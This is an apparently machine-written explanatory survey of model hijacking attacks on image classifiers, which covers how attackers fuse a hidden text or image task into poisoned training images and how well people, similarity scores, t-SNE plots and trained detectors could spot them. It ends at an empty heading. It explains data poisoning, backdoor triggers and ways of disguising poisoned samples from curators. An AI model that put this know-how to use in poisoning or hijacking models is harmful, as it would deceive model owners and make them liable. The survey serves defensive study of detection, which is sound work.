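# The stealth of hijacked neural networks: whether their images and outputs can be told from clean ones

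## How a second task is hidden in an image classifier, and where it could be noticed

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane", "dog" or "horse". It learns from a training set of labeled pictures. A training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until most of its answers match those labels. The model's owner often gets some of the pictures from users, partners in a joint project, the web, or ready-made collections that strangers have put online.

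In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2022, Salem, Backes and Zhang described an attack they called model hijacking. An attacker secretly adds pictures to the training set so that the model learns both the task its owner wants (the original task) and one the attacker chose (the hijacking task). The original task might be sorting photographs into ten classes of object, while the hijacking task might be reading handwritten digits, sorting faces or rating restaurant reviews. If the attack works, the model still sorts photographs about as well as before, so the owner has no obvious reason to investigate. Whether an owner who does investigate would find anything depends largely on where they look.

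### From a review to an airplane and back

*Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that hides a text task in an image classifier. The attacker has a set of Yelp reviews, each rated from 1 to 5 stars, and wants a model that predicts the rating from the text. One 1-star review begins "The worst dental office I ever been". The victim is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. The classifier cannot take text, so the attacker has to turn each review into a picture, preferably one that looks as if it belongs in CIFAR-10.

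A network called the Blender does the conversion:

1. BERT, a language model, turns the review into features, which are lists of numbers that capture what the text is about. The attacker has already fine-tuned BERT on Yelp reviews.
2. A small network called the adapter reshapes these features so that an image network can handle them.
3. The attacker picks a container image, which is an ordinary photograph. Suppose it shows a dog.
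4. One encoder compresses the adapted text features, a second encoder compresses the photograph, and a decoder builds a new picture out of both.

The new picture, called the fused image, looks like the dog with a few faint artifacts, but its pixels also carry the features of the review. A Blender with a single encoder for both inputs takes less compute and works about as well.

CIFAR-10 has no label for "1 star", so the attacker uses a fixed table to pair each star rating with one of the owner's labels. This table pairs 1 star with "airplane". The attacker then adds the dog image containing the dental review to the training set with the label "airplane". The pairing ignores what the labels mean and, in the published examples, follows the order of the two lists. When the victim is a digit classifier, 5 stars becomes the digit 4, the fifth digit counting from zero. When Zhang and colleagues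 hid a Chinese news classifier in a CIFAR-10 model, "airplane" stood for sports.

Zhang and colleagues made 5,000 fused images this way, 1,000 for each star rating. They used only 100 container photographs, so each photograph served about fifty reviews. They then added the fused images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which makes the poisoning rate about 9% of the combined set. (Their own figure for 5,000 fused images is 8.3%, but it divides by 60,000 clean images, and CIFAR-10 only has that many if one counts the test images too.)

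The owner trains the model in the usual way and puts it online. Later, the attacker fuses a new review with an unknown rating into a container image and sends the result to the model as a query. The model classifies the image as "airplane", which the attacker looks up in the table to get a rating of 1 star. To the owner, it looks like the model misclassified a photograph of a dog.

### Two losses that pull against each other

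The quality of the disguise depends on how the attacker trains the Blender. A loss is a number that measures how far a network's output is from what its maker wants, and training consists of making that number smaller. The Blender has two of them. Write *c* for the container image, *h* for the hijacking input (here the review) and *f* for the fused image. The visual loss is the squared difference between the pixels of the fused image and those of the container:

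$$L_{\text{visual}} = \lVert f - c \rVert^2$$

The semantic loss compares features instead of pixels:

$$L_{\text{semantic}} = \lVert T(h) - F(f) \rVert^2$$

*F* is an existing image network that extracts features from the fused image. *T* is BERT, the adapter and one more layer that makes the text features the same length as the image features. Training the Blender minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses.

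They conflict because a visual loss of zero would make every fused image identical to its container, and *F* would return dog features regardless of the review. The training set would then contain the same dog about fifty times under several different labels. No model can learn star ratings from identical pictures, so some difference in the pixels has to remain. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues tried leaving out the Blender and using the adapter's output directly as a picture. The results looked like random noise, which anyone looking through the training set would notice.

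So a set of fused images always contains some detectable trace, at least in principle. But the difference between a fused image and its container may be tiny, and a defender normally doesn't have the container for comparison.

### How the attacks differ

The earlier attacks, from 2022, hide one image task inside another. Salem and colleagues called their network the Camouflager and its output camouflaged samples, but its layout is nearly the same as the Blender's, with two encoders, one decoder, a visual loss and a semantic loss. Their basic version, the Chameleon attack, measures both losses as absolute rather than squared differences. It also uses one fixed image network to extract features from the hijacking input and the fused image, so the target of the semantic loss stays fixed. In the Blender, part of *T* trains along with everything else, so the two sets of features can move towards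 each other.

Chameleon works well when the two collections look very different, as with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs. It does less well when both collections consist of photographs. Salem and colleagues tried CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with an eight-class task built from three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling). The features of the fused images stayed too close to those of the containers. Their remedy was the Adverse Chameleon attack, which subtracts a third term:

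$$L = \lVert f - c \rVert + \lVert F(f) - F(h) \rVert - \lVert F(f) - F(c) \rVert$$

The total decreases as the fused image's features move away from the container's. That separation helps the hijacking task, but it also makes the fused image less typical of its apparent class in feature space, which is one place a defender might look.

The 2022 attacks also used far more fused images. The standard setting added 40,000 to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so fused images made up about 44% of the combined set. For the easy digit task, 10,000 were enough, or 17%.

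*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved the attack into distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that train a model almost as well as the large sets they compress. An owner might download one to save money when fine-tuning an existing network. In this attack, the stranger who supplies the set is the attacker. A network called the Transporter first makes fused images ("osmosis samples"), again with a visual and a semantic loss. This time each loss has a weight, so the attacker can adjust the balance between a better disguise and a stronger hidden task.

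The attacker then distills the fused images into a smaller set. They cut each image into patches, score the patches for realism and join four high-scoring ones into a new picture. Each picture gets a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes, instead of a single-class label. The attacker then uses a further loss to adjust the pictures so that a network training on them follows nearly the same path as one training on the full set of fused images. The final set has 50 images per class, or 500 for a ten-class task.

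A person could look at all five hundred pictures. But a collage of four patches would be obvious among ordinary photographs and not in a distilled set, because some legitimate distillation methods also make collages. There is also no clean majority to compare the fused images with, because in the basic attack the whole set is made from them.

### How well the hidden task works

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task when the queries are fused images.

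| Attack | Hijacking task | Original task | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | 99% |
| Chameleon | MNIST digits | CelebA | 99.5% |
| Adverse Chameleon | CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% (disputed, see below) |
| Adverse Chameleon | CIFAR-10 objects | CelebA | 56.8% or 58.6% |
| Blender | Sogou news, 5 topics | MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 94%, 94%, 95% |
| Blender | Yelp reviews, 5 ratings | MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 65%, 68%, 65% |
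| Osmosis Distillation | 10-class image tasks | several | above 96% |
| Osmosis Distillation | 100-class image tasks | several | above 64% |

(STL-10 is a collection of larger object photographs.)

Hiding the task lowers accuracy on Yelp only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the full set of Yelp reviews, and the hijacked models came within 1 to 4 percentage points of it. That puts the ordinary classifier at about 69%, where guessing among the five ratings would give 20%. The Yelp figures are lower than the others because a 3-star review is hard to tell from a 4-star one. For Sogou, the gap between the hijacked and ordinary classifiers was about one point.

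The 2022 paper is inconsistent about which of the two Adverse Chameleon figures belongs to which hijacking task. In the introduction, Salem and colleagues give 73.7% for CelebA and 58.6% for CIFAR-10. In the results section, they give 73.7% for CIFAR-10 and 56.8% for CelebA. In the conclusion, and in the tests that vary the number of container images and of fused images, 73.7% is again the figure for CelebA. A 2021 preprint with the same title, by Salem, Backes and Zhang, has the same conflict between introduction and results.

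The 73.7% almost certainly belongs to CelebA faces hidden in a CIFAR-10 model, which means the results section has the two cases the wrong way round. With CelebA hidden in a CIFAR-10 model, plain Chameleon reached 65.7%, which Salem and colleagues describe as 14.3% less than an attack with no disguise. The undisguised attack must then have reached 80.0%, which is the undisguised figure given beside 73.7% in the results section. The results section also links the 56.8% to a 2.6% gain on the original task, which one paragraph earlier was attributed to the CelebA model. The paper does not show whether the correct figure for the other case is 56.8% or 58.6%.

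### Backdoors and reprogramming

Hijacking resembles two older attacks, and a defence against either of those may not carry over.

A backdoor attack also starts with extra training images. In the classic version, the attacker puts a small white square, called the trigger, in the corner of some pictures and gives them all the same label. After training, the model gives that label to any picture with the square. Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is just to return a certain label whenever the trigger appears. Backdoors are easier for a defender because all the bad pictures share one pattern and point to one class. Fused images are supposed to share no pattern, and their labels spread over several classes. Salem and colleagues conclude that catching one fused image does not help catch the next. This is fair in that the images share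 no trigger, but all fused images in an attack come from the same decoder, which can leave its own texture in them.

Adversarial reprogramming gives a classifier a second task without changing its training data or weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) started with finished classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They used their access to the network's weights to compute one fixed pattern, the "program", and placed each small input picture in the middle of it. The network then classified a picture with three squares as "white shark", and a table, used as in hijacking, converted that label back to the number three. Because a reprogrammed model is a clean model, inspecting its training data or weights would reveal nothing. However, the queries all contain the same pattern, and Salem and colleagues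 point out that an owner who knows the pattern can easily patch the model against it.

### The two harms

The first harm that Salem and colleagues describe is liability. An attacker could turn a harmless classifier into one that recognises faces in pornographic films, and the owner would appear to be offering that service. Zhang and colleagues add that the hidden task need not work well to cause this harm, since one successful case might be enough to support an accusation.

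The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs a service on a model that someone else pays to host. Salem and colleagues quote Google's hosting prices in Europe, from $0.11 to $2.44 an hour.

The evidence for both harms consists of scenarios and price lists, with no recorded cases. The liability scenario is plausible enough, but the claim that the attacker gets free computing is less convincing, at least for the Yelp attack. There, the attacker has to run every review through a BERT model they have already fine-tuned on Yelp before sending it. If they kept the model's last layer instead of discarding it, the model would predict the star rating without the victim's network. The claim is stronger for reprogramming, where the attacker only adds a stored pattern to each input and the victim's network does nearly all the computation.

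### Where evidence can appear

A hijacking may leave traces in five places, and different people have access to each. The data curator assembles the training set, and the owner runs the model. An outside auditor can examine whatever the owner hands over, but otherwise can only send queries like any customer.

| Place | What might give the attack away | Data curator | Owner | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
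| Training images with their labels | A dog with the label "airplane"; many near-copies of one photograph under different labels | Yes | Yes, if the owner has the set | If the owner shares it |
| Answers on clean images | Lower accuracy than a clean reference model | No | Yes | Yes, by sending test images |
| Incoming queries | Traces of the fusing in the pixels | No | Yes | If the owner shares logs |
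| Answers on those queries | Labels that do not fit the picture; unusual confidence | No | Yes | If the owner shares logs |
| Weights | Unusual internal responses to some images | No | Yes | If the owner shares them |

A clean reference model has the same architecture and training procedure as the suspect model, but its training set contains no fused images. Researchers can always train one because they know which images they fused. An owner who does not know whether the training set is clean may have no data they can trust to train one.

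The Yelp attack leaves two clues that a curator could notice. The containers are random photographs from ten classes and the label depends only on the review, so about nine in ten labels will be wrong for the picture. The fifty fused images from each container should also look very much alike. Finding either clue doesn't require a detector designed for hijacking, but someone has to check labels or search for near-copies.

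Other attacks leave evidence in different places. In *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains the model, either as a contractor or as the uploader of a free model, so the owner may never hold the poisoned training set. Because no one else checks the training data, the attacker does not disguise the hijacking images as the owner's, and the later queries also look out of place. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) instead hijacks translation and summarisation models. It leaves the input text unmodified and hides the second answer in which common words the model uses, so screening incoming queries would not detect the attack.

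### What a detector's score means

Most of the evidence in these five places is a score that a detector assigns to an image or an answer. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of fused images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fused image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

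None of these numbers depends on how common fused images are. That share is the base rate, and it largely decides whether an alarm is worth anything. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and let one query in 10,000 be a fused image. In a million queries there are 100 fused images, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean queries, which is 9,999. Out of 10,098 alarms, 99 are right, or about 1%. In general, with base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

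$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1 - b)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this point to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raise a false alarm on about one harmless event in a hundred. Rare exceptions achieve one in a thousand, but even at that rate only 9% of the alarms in the example above would be correct. This calculation treats each query separately, and an owner who adds up the alarms for each customer has more evidence.

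A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show a detector whose ROC curve looks excellent but which raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones when there is one attack per hundred harmless items. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They recommend reporting precision and looking at the curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate.

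The same detector's alarms would be correct much more often for a curator checking training data than for an owner watching queries. In the Yelp attack, 5,000 of the 55,000 training images are fused. A detector that catches 99% of fused images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 4,950 fused images and 500 clean ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct.

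## What people can see in a fused image, and what similarity scores add

A data curator's simplest check is to look at the pictures. That might be enough to catch the earliest fused images, since Salem and colleagues list "unnatural" artifacts among the limitations of their attack. For future work, they suggest a larger Camouflager, a heavier weight on the visual loss, or an extra network that penalises odd-looking pictures.

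Zhang and colleagues are more critical of the 2022 attack's images, pointing out that MNIST digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs remain visible. A curator could notice that a photograph is damaged and perhaps read the digit.

The Blender's images don't have this problem, partly because of the task. A handwritten digit can show through a photograph, but the BERT features of a restaurant review have no recognisable shape, so a poor disguise just looks like noise. Zhang and colleagues admit that some noise remains. They trained Blenders for 50 to 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and found that the pictures stopped improving at around 200. The attack success rate and the utility hardly changed over the whole range, so an attacker can get cleaner pictures by training for up to about 200 epochs, with little effect on the hidden task.

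All of this rests on authors looking at samples of their own pictures. None of the three papers on fused images reports an experiment with human participants, and there seems to be none elsewhere in the hijacking literature. The CAMH attack doesn't disguise its images, and Two-in-One works on text, so neither has a fused image to test. In the formula Shi and colleagues use to score patches for realism, the "human observer" is the label that came with the dataset. They reason that people labelled the original pictures, so the label stands for what a person would see. But those people saw the pictures before anything was fused into them.

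### Alone, beside the container, or with the label

Whether a person notices a fused image depends a lot on what else they can see.

An owner who looks through incoming queries sees each image alone, so they have to decide from general experience whether a blotch or some grain is suspicious. This is difficult with small images. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, which is less than a centimetre on an ordinary monitor, and even a clean one looks blurry when enlarged.

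A fused image is much easier to spot beside its container, because any difference between the two must come from the fusing. Defenders can rarely make this comparison. Zhang and colleagues removed their 100 container photographs from the training set, so the curator would not have the originals. Salem and colleagues drew their containers from the original dataset and do not mention removing them, so the curator may hold both versions without knowing it.

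A curator normally sees each training image with its label, and can notice that a picture of a dog is labeled "airplane" even if the picture has no visible noise. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and proposed choosing containers that are hard to identify. They trained a classifier, ranked the photographs it got wrong by its confidence, and picked containers by hand from those with the highest confidence. They consider the resulting pictures hard for a person to label, but they did not test this with people.

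### What people noticed in backdoor images

The nearest evidence comes from backdoor research, which has tested altered images on people. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a trigger that warps the whole image very slightly. The researchers mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with a warped copy of each. Forty people learned how the attack worked, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. The researchers repeated the test with four older kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each kind. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

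| Trigger | Altered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Faint stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

Participants distinguished Nguyen and Tran's altered images from clean ones better than chance. They rejected 61.4% of the altered images (the true positive rate) and 17.4% of the clean ones (the false positive rate), which gives an AUC of about 0.81 under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements. Nguyen and Tran conclude that humans cannot detect their images because they compare the 38.6% that participants accepted with the 50% that guessing would give. But people who were guessing would also have rejected half of the clean images.

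It would still be a poor screening method. A curator with the same error rates who checked the 55,000 training images of the Yelp attack would flag 3,070 of the 5,000 fused images and 8,700 clean ones, so about 26% of the flagged images would be fused. At one image per second, the check would take more than 15 hours.

These participants also had advantages that a curator may lack. They knew what kind of change to look for, and every warped sign was in the same set as its original. Traffic signs also have regular, standard outlines, which dogs don't, and the two warped images that people caught most often were a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

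*Megatron* (2024) describes a backdoor attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Volunteers saw each clean image beside its altered version and rated how similar they were, where 5 meant "look exactly the same". More than half of the altered images scored above 4.9. The volunteers then had to pick the altered image from each pair. For about half of the images, they were right less than 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

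This is better evidence of invisibility than the WaNet test, because the volunteers had the original to compare with. But it describes the typical image and doesn't show how obvious the worst ones were. The worst ones matter to an attacker because a single one is enough to make a curator suspicious. If only 1% of the 5,000 fused images in the Yelp attack looked clearly wrong, the training set would contain 50 of them.

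What a person notices may also depend on how clean the other pictures look. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, describe an attack that puts a trigger into generated training pictures. They argue that triggers are harder to find in these pictures because they already contain artifacts. The same may be true of Osmosis Distillation's collages.

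The results of these human tests don't transfer directly to hijacking. A fused image probably needs a larger change than a backdoored one, because it has to carry enough of a digit or a review for the model to classify it, while a backdoor trigger only has to switch on one response. On the other hand, most of the backdoors in the WaNet test used one pattern throughout, so participants could learn to look for it. Fused images from one attack may share a texture, but their hidden content varies.

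### A test that would settle the question

A researcher could cheaply test people on fused images by showing them two pictures at a time, one fused and one clean, made from different photographs, and asking which one is altered. This design, called a two-alternative forced choice, avoids the problem that some people call pictures fake more readily than others, because everyone must pick exactly one. Under standard assumptions, the share of correct answers equals the AUC, so the researcher could compare people directly with a trained detector.

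How many answers would the study need? Suppose the true accuracy is 60%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula gives

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5} \right)^2 \approx 194$$

or about 200 judgements. To detect an accuracy of 55%, the study would need about 780.

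The formula assumes independent judgements. If ten people each judge the same 20 pairs, their 200 answers are not independent, because a sharp-eyed participant will do well on many pairs and an obvious pair will be easy for everyone. If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between one person's answers is just 0.05, the number of answers needed rises from 194 to about 380. The forty people in the WaNet test gave 2,000 answers about only 50 images, which is weaker evidence than 2,000 independent answers would be.

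A result near 50% would also need careful wording. If participants get 100 out of 200 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, so they might still have a slight ability to spot the fused images.

The clean pictures need the same resizing and file compression as the fused ones, or participants may learn to spot the compression. Some clean pictures should also go through an encoder and decoder with nothing hidden in them. If participants flag those as often as the fused images, they are noticing the decoder's blur, not the hijacking input. Participants should get practice with feedback, since a curator who suspects an attack can learn too. Separate groups could then see the fused image beside its container or with its label.

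### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

A similarity score is quicker to obtain than a human judgement, and anyone with the images can reproduce it. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three common scores on backdoor images. The papers on fused images report none of these three.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between matching pixels. Brightness in an ordinary image runs from 0 to 255, so

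$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and a higher number means a closer match. To see what a PSNR means in practice, one can turn the formula around. The typical error per pixel is 255 divided by 10 to the power of PSNR/20. At 44 dB it is about 1.6 grey levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice. At 20 dB it is about 25.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small regions of the two images in three respects and multiplies the results:

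$$\text{SSIM} = B \times C \times S$$

Here *B* compares average brightness, *C* compares contrast, and *S* measures whether light and dark areas fall in the same places. The general version raises each factor to a power that sets its weight, but these powers are usually 1. Identical images score 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a trained image network and measures how far apart their features are at several layers. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

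PSNR does not depend on where the errors are. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so changing a square of nine pixels by 128 grey levels each gives a mean squared error of 9 × 128² / 1,024 = 144. Making every pixel of the original 12 levels brighter gives the same error, 12² = 144. Both changed images have a PSNR of 26.5 dB, but the first has an obvious patch and the second just looks slightly lighter.

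A high PSNR for a fused image is also unimpressive because the attacker trained the network to do well on this measure. The Blender's visual loss is the squared pixel difference between the fused image and the container, and PSNR is the same quantity on a different scale.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found similar problems with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make an already trained classifier go wrong. They let every attack change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels, yet some attacks produced clean-looking pictures and others left visible speckles. The size of an improvement can also depend on the score used. When they modified one well-known attack to make it less visible, LPIPS improved by 31% but a version of SSIM improved by only 3%. They consider no measure of invisibility perfect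 and report nine.

Two of the nine metrics need no original for comparison, and a third compares whole collections of images. These are the three a defender could use. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all require the original (container) image, so a researcher can use them to measure how much the attacker changed, but they are of little help to a curator who has only the fused image.

Dai and colleagues also argue for comparing the visibility of two attacks at the same success rate, since a weak attack can easily look clean. This applies to hijacking too. When Zhang and colleagues say that their images look more natural than those of 2022, they are comparing a text task with 65% to 95% success to a digit task with 99%, and the hidden content is also different.

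Researchers should check that a score matches people's judgments before relying on it. *SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) did this for a score of how well an animal blends into its surroundings. In a forced-choice study, 94 participants made 2,390 comparisons of how hard two animals were to spot, and the score matched their choices 78.82% of the time. An older score, which compares the animal's features with the background's, was high for a plainly visible polar bear because its colour and lighting resembled the background's. No such study exists for fused images, so nobody knows at what PSNR or LPIPS value a curator would start to notice a difference.

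### Distances to the nearest clean image

Salem and colleagues reported one number for visual similarity, which can be calculated without the container. They sampled 1,000 fused images, 1,000 original images and 1,000 undisguised hijacking images. For each fused or undisguised image, they found the closest original and measured the Euclidean distance to it (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences), then averaged the distances.

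| Hijacking task | Original task | Fused | Undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| MNIST | CelebA | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | about 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | about 1.2 |

(The last two undisguised figures follow from the ratios of 2.5 and 1.6 that they give.)

Salem and colleagues say that the disguise lowers the distance by about 82% and 56% in the two MNIST cases, but the true reductions are about 45% and 36%. They seem to have divided the drop by the final distance instead of the starting one. In the first case, the distance falls from 0.93 to 0.51, and that drop of 0.42 is 82% of 0.51 but only 45% of 0.93.

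The more serious problem is that the similarity scores have no baseline. They show that a fused image is closer to the originals than an undisguised digit is, as expected. A defender also needs to know how far a new, clean photograph typically lies from its nearest neighbour. Fused images at 0.51 would blend in well on this measure if new CIFAR-10 photographs were typically 0.50 away, but would stand out if they were typically 0.30 away.

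In the table, the fused images score 0.51 and 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 both times on CelebA, regardless of the hidden task or the version of the attack. This is what one would expect if the score mostly reflects how far apart the photographs in each collection are and depends little on the fusing. Scoring a few hundred clean test images would have been enough to check this.

The units are also unclear. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Salem and colleagues used, a distance of 0.93 would mean a typical error of about 0.6 grey levels. No handwritten digit is that close to a photograph, so the figures must be on some other scale and cannot be converted to PSNR. To save memory, Salem and colleagues worked in batches of 100. If this means that each image had only 100 originals to match against, the distances came out larger than a full search would give.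 Like PSNR, this measure favours blurry images, because a smooth picture tends to be closer to most photographs than another sharp photograph is.

### Overlapping dots in a t-SNE plot

The other visual evidence in these papers comes from t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. Each image is represented by a long list of numbers, either its pixels or its features inside a network. The method places one dot per image and moves the dots until images with similar lists sit close together. It is designed mainly to preserve each dot's nearest neighbours. Larger distances on the page mean much less, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting positions.

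Salem and colleagues plotted 100 fused, 100 original and 100 undisguised hijacking images. The fused images fell among the originals, and most of the undisguised ones did not. But a fused image is mostly its container's pixels, so it should fall among photographs even if the digit inside is easy to see.

Shi and colleagues compared features instead of pixels, taking them from the penultimate layer of the victim model, just before it outputs a label. They plotted the features of their distilled fused images with those of a clean distilled set, both for MNIST hidden in CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of photographs) hidden in CIFAR-100 (100 classes of objects). In both cases the dots for the two sets were thoroughly mixed. They say this "proves" that the two sets are indistinguishable at the feature level, and that owners would have difficulty detecting the attack by analysing features.

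It proves neither. The penultimate layer of ResNet18, one of the victim models, produces 512 numbers per image, and the plot reduces them to two. If 511 of those numbers varied randomly from image to image, with a standard deviation of 1, and the last was 0 for every clean image and 1 for every fused one, the squared distance between two images would be about 1,022, give or take 64. The last number would add at most 1 to that, which has almost no effect on which images are neighbours. So t-SNE would mix the two sets completely, even though a detector could separate them without error using the last number alone.

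Real features are messier than this, but a detector is trained to find the small, consistent differences that t-SNE doesn't show. Training one on the same features would have tested the claim directly.

The victim model's features are also a questionable way to judge whether fused images look clean. The model has learned to give the same label to an airplane and to a fused image whose hidden digit maps to "airplane". Because the model computes the label from these features, a successful hijacking will tend to make the two images' features more similar. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect success at the hidden task rather than how clean the images look.

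A plot with clear separation would be more informative, because a detector could probably use a difference that people can see. Overlap in a plot doesn't settle whether a detector could tell the groups apart.

### Clean to the eye, odd to the network

An image that looks clean to a person can still affect a network in an unusual way. Liu and colleagues looked for this in six backdoor attacks with a "stealth score" based on mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. They estimated how much information the last hidden layer carries about the input image and about the model's prediction. At several points during training, they compared these two quantities for the poisoned class, which contained the altered images, with the average for the clean classes. The stealth score is the average gap, so a lower score means the poisoned class develops more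 like a clean one.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images in each class altered, BadNets, which stamps a visible patch on the picture, had the best score, 0.28. WaNet scored 0.40, and FTrojan had the worst score, 0.55. FTrojan hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, and its pictures have a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of about 1.00, so a person would see nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network learns a simple, prominent patch quickly and can still process the rest of the picture, whereas a faint trigger spread over the whole image disturbs the network's features more.

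Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, and the ranking is not very stable. When only 1% of the images were altered, the BadNets score rose to 0.48. An attack that keeps the correct labels did slightly better at 0.46, though it used a different poisoning rate. The same attack beat BadNets on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

A low stealth score doesn't mean that an attack is hard to detect. In Liu and colleagues' t-SNE plots of the last hidden layer, the BadNets images formed their own cluster, even though BadNets had the best score. To calculate the score, the researchers also had to know which images were altered, which is what a defender is trying to find out.

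Still, the FTrojan result is a good reason not to treat a high PSNR as proof of stealth. The gap between what people see and the features the network extracts could well be larger for hijacking, since the semantic loss is designed to change an image's features while the visual loss preserves its appearance. Nobody has calculated the stealth score for a hijacked model, and it would need some adapting because it relies on clean classes for comparison. The Yelp attack uses five of CIFAR-10's ten labels, which leaves five clean classes, but a hidden digit task uses all ten and leaves none.

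## Whether a trained detector can separate fused images from clean ones

If fused images look clean to people but odd to networks, a defender could train a network to recognise them. None of the three papers on fused images reports a test of this, and there seems to be none elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, where researchers have built and tested detectors for years.

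### The best possible detector

Take a test set with equal numbers of clean and fused images. A detector's accuracy is then the average of its true positive rate (TPR) and the share of clean images it passes, which is one minus its false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{FPR}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

Statisticians call the largest possible value of TPR − FPR, over all conceivable detectors, the total variation distance between the two kinds of image. It is 0 if both kinds follow exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible detector is therefore right with probability

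$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

where TV is that distance. This ideal detector flags every picture that is more probable as a fused image than as a clean one. Nobody can build it directly, because nobody knows the exact probability of a photograph, so researchers train detectors and see how well they do.

A detector's success is more informative than its failure. If a detector reaches 90% accuracy on new images, the distance is at least 0.8, give or take sampling error, even if every other detector fails. An accuracy of 50% shows only that the distance is at least 0, which is true of any two kinds of image.

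The distance also limits detection at a low false positive rate, because the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the distance. If the distance were 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean image in a thousand could catch at most 10.1% of the fused ones.

### A successful hijacking implies a difference

The published results show that the distance between fused and clean images is not close to zero, at least for some pictures. In the attack that hides Sogou news in a CIFAR-10 model, the five news topics use the first five labels, which do not include "truck". The hijacked model has a utility of 93%, so it mislabels about 7% of clean trucks if trucks are typical of the ten classes. When the attacker fuses a news article into a photograph of a truck, the model returns the correct topic's label instead of "truck" about 94% of the time.

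One simple rule is to flag any picture of a truck that the hijacked model does not classify as a truck. This rule catches at least 94% of the fused trucks and wrongly flags about 7% of the clean ones, so the distance between fused and clean pictures of trucks is at least about 0.87 (0.94 − 0.07).

Some of this difference may come from the choice of photographs rather than the fusing. The attack uses the same 100 containers for training and for queries, so the model may have learned to treat those trucks as a special case. But if the hidden task works this well, the fused images must differ statistically from clean ones.

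This rule is not much use to a defender. The owner would need another way to know that a picture shows a truck, and would still flag one clean truck in fourteen. A curator checking a training set has no hijacked model to use. Both would be better off with a detector that needs only the pixels.

### How a steganalysis network works

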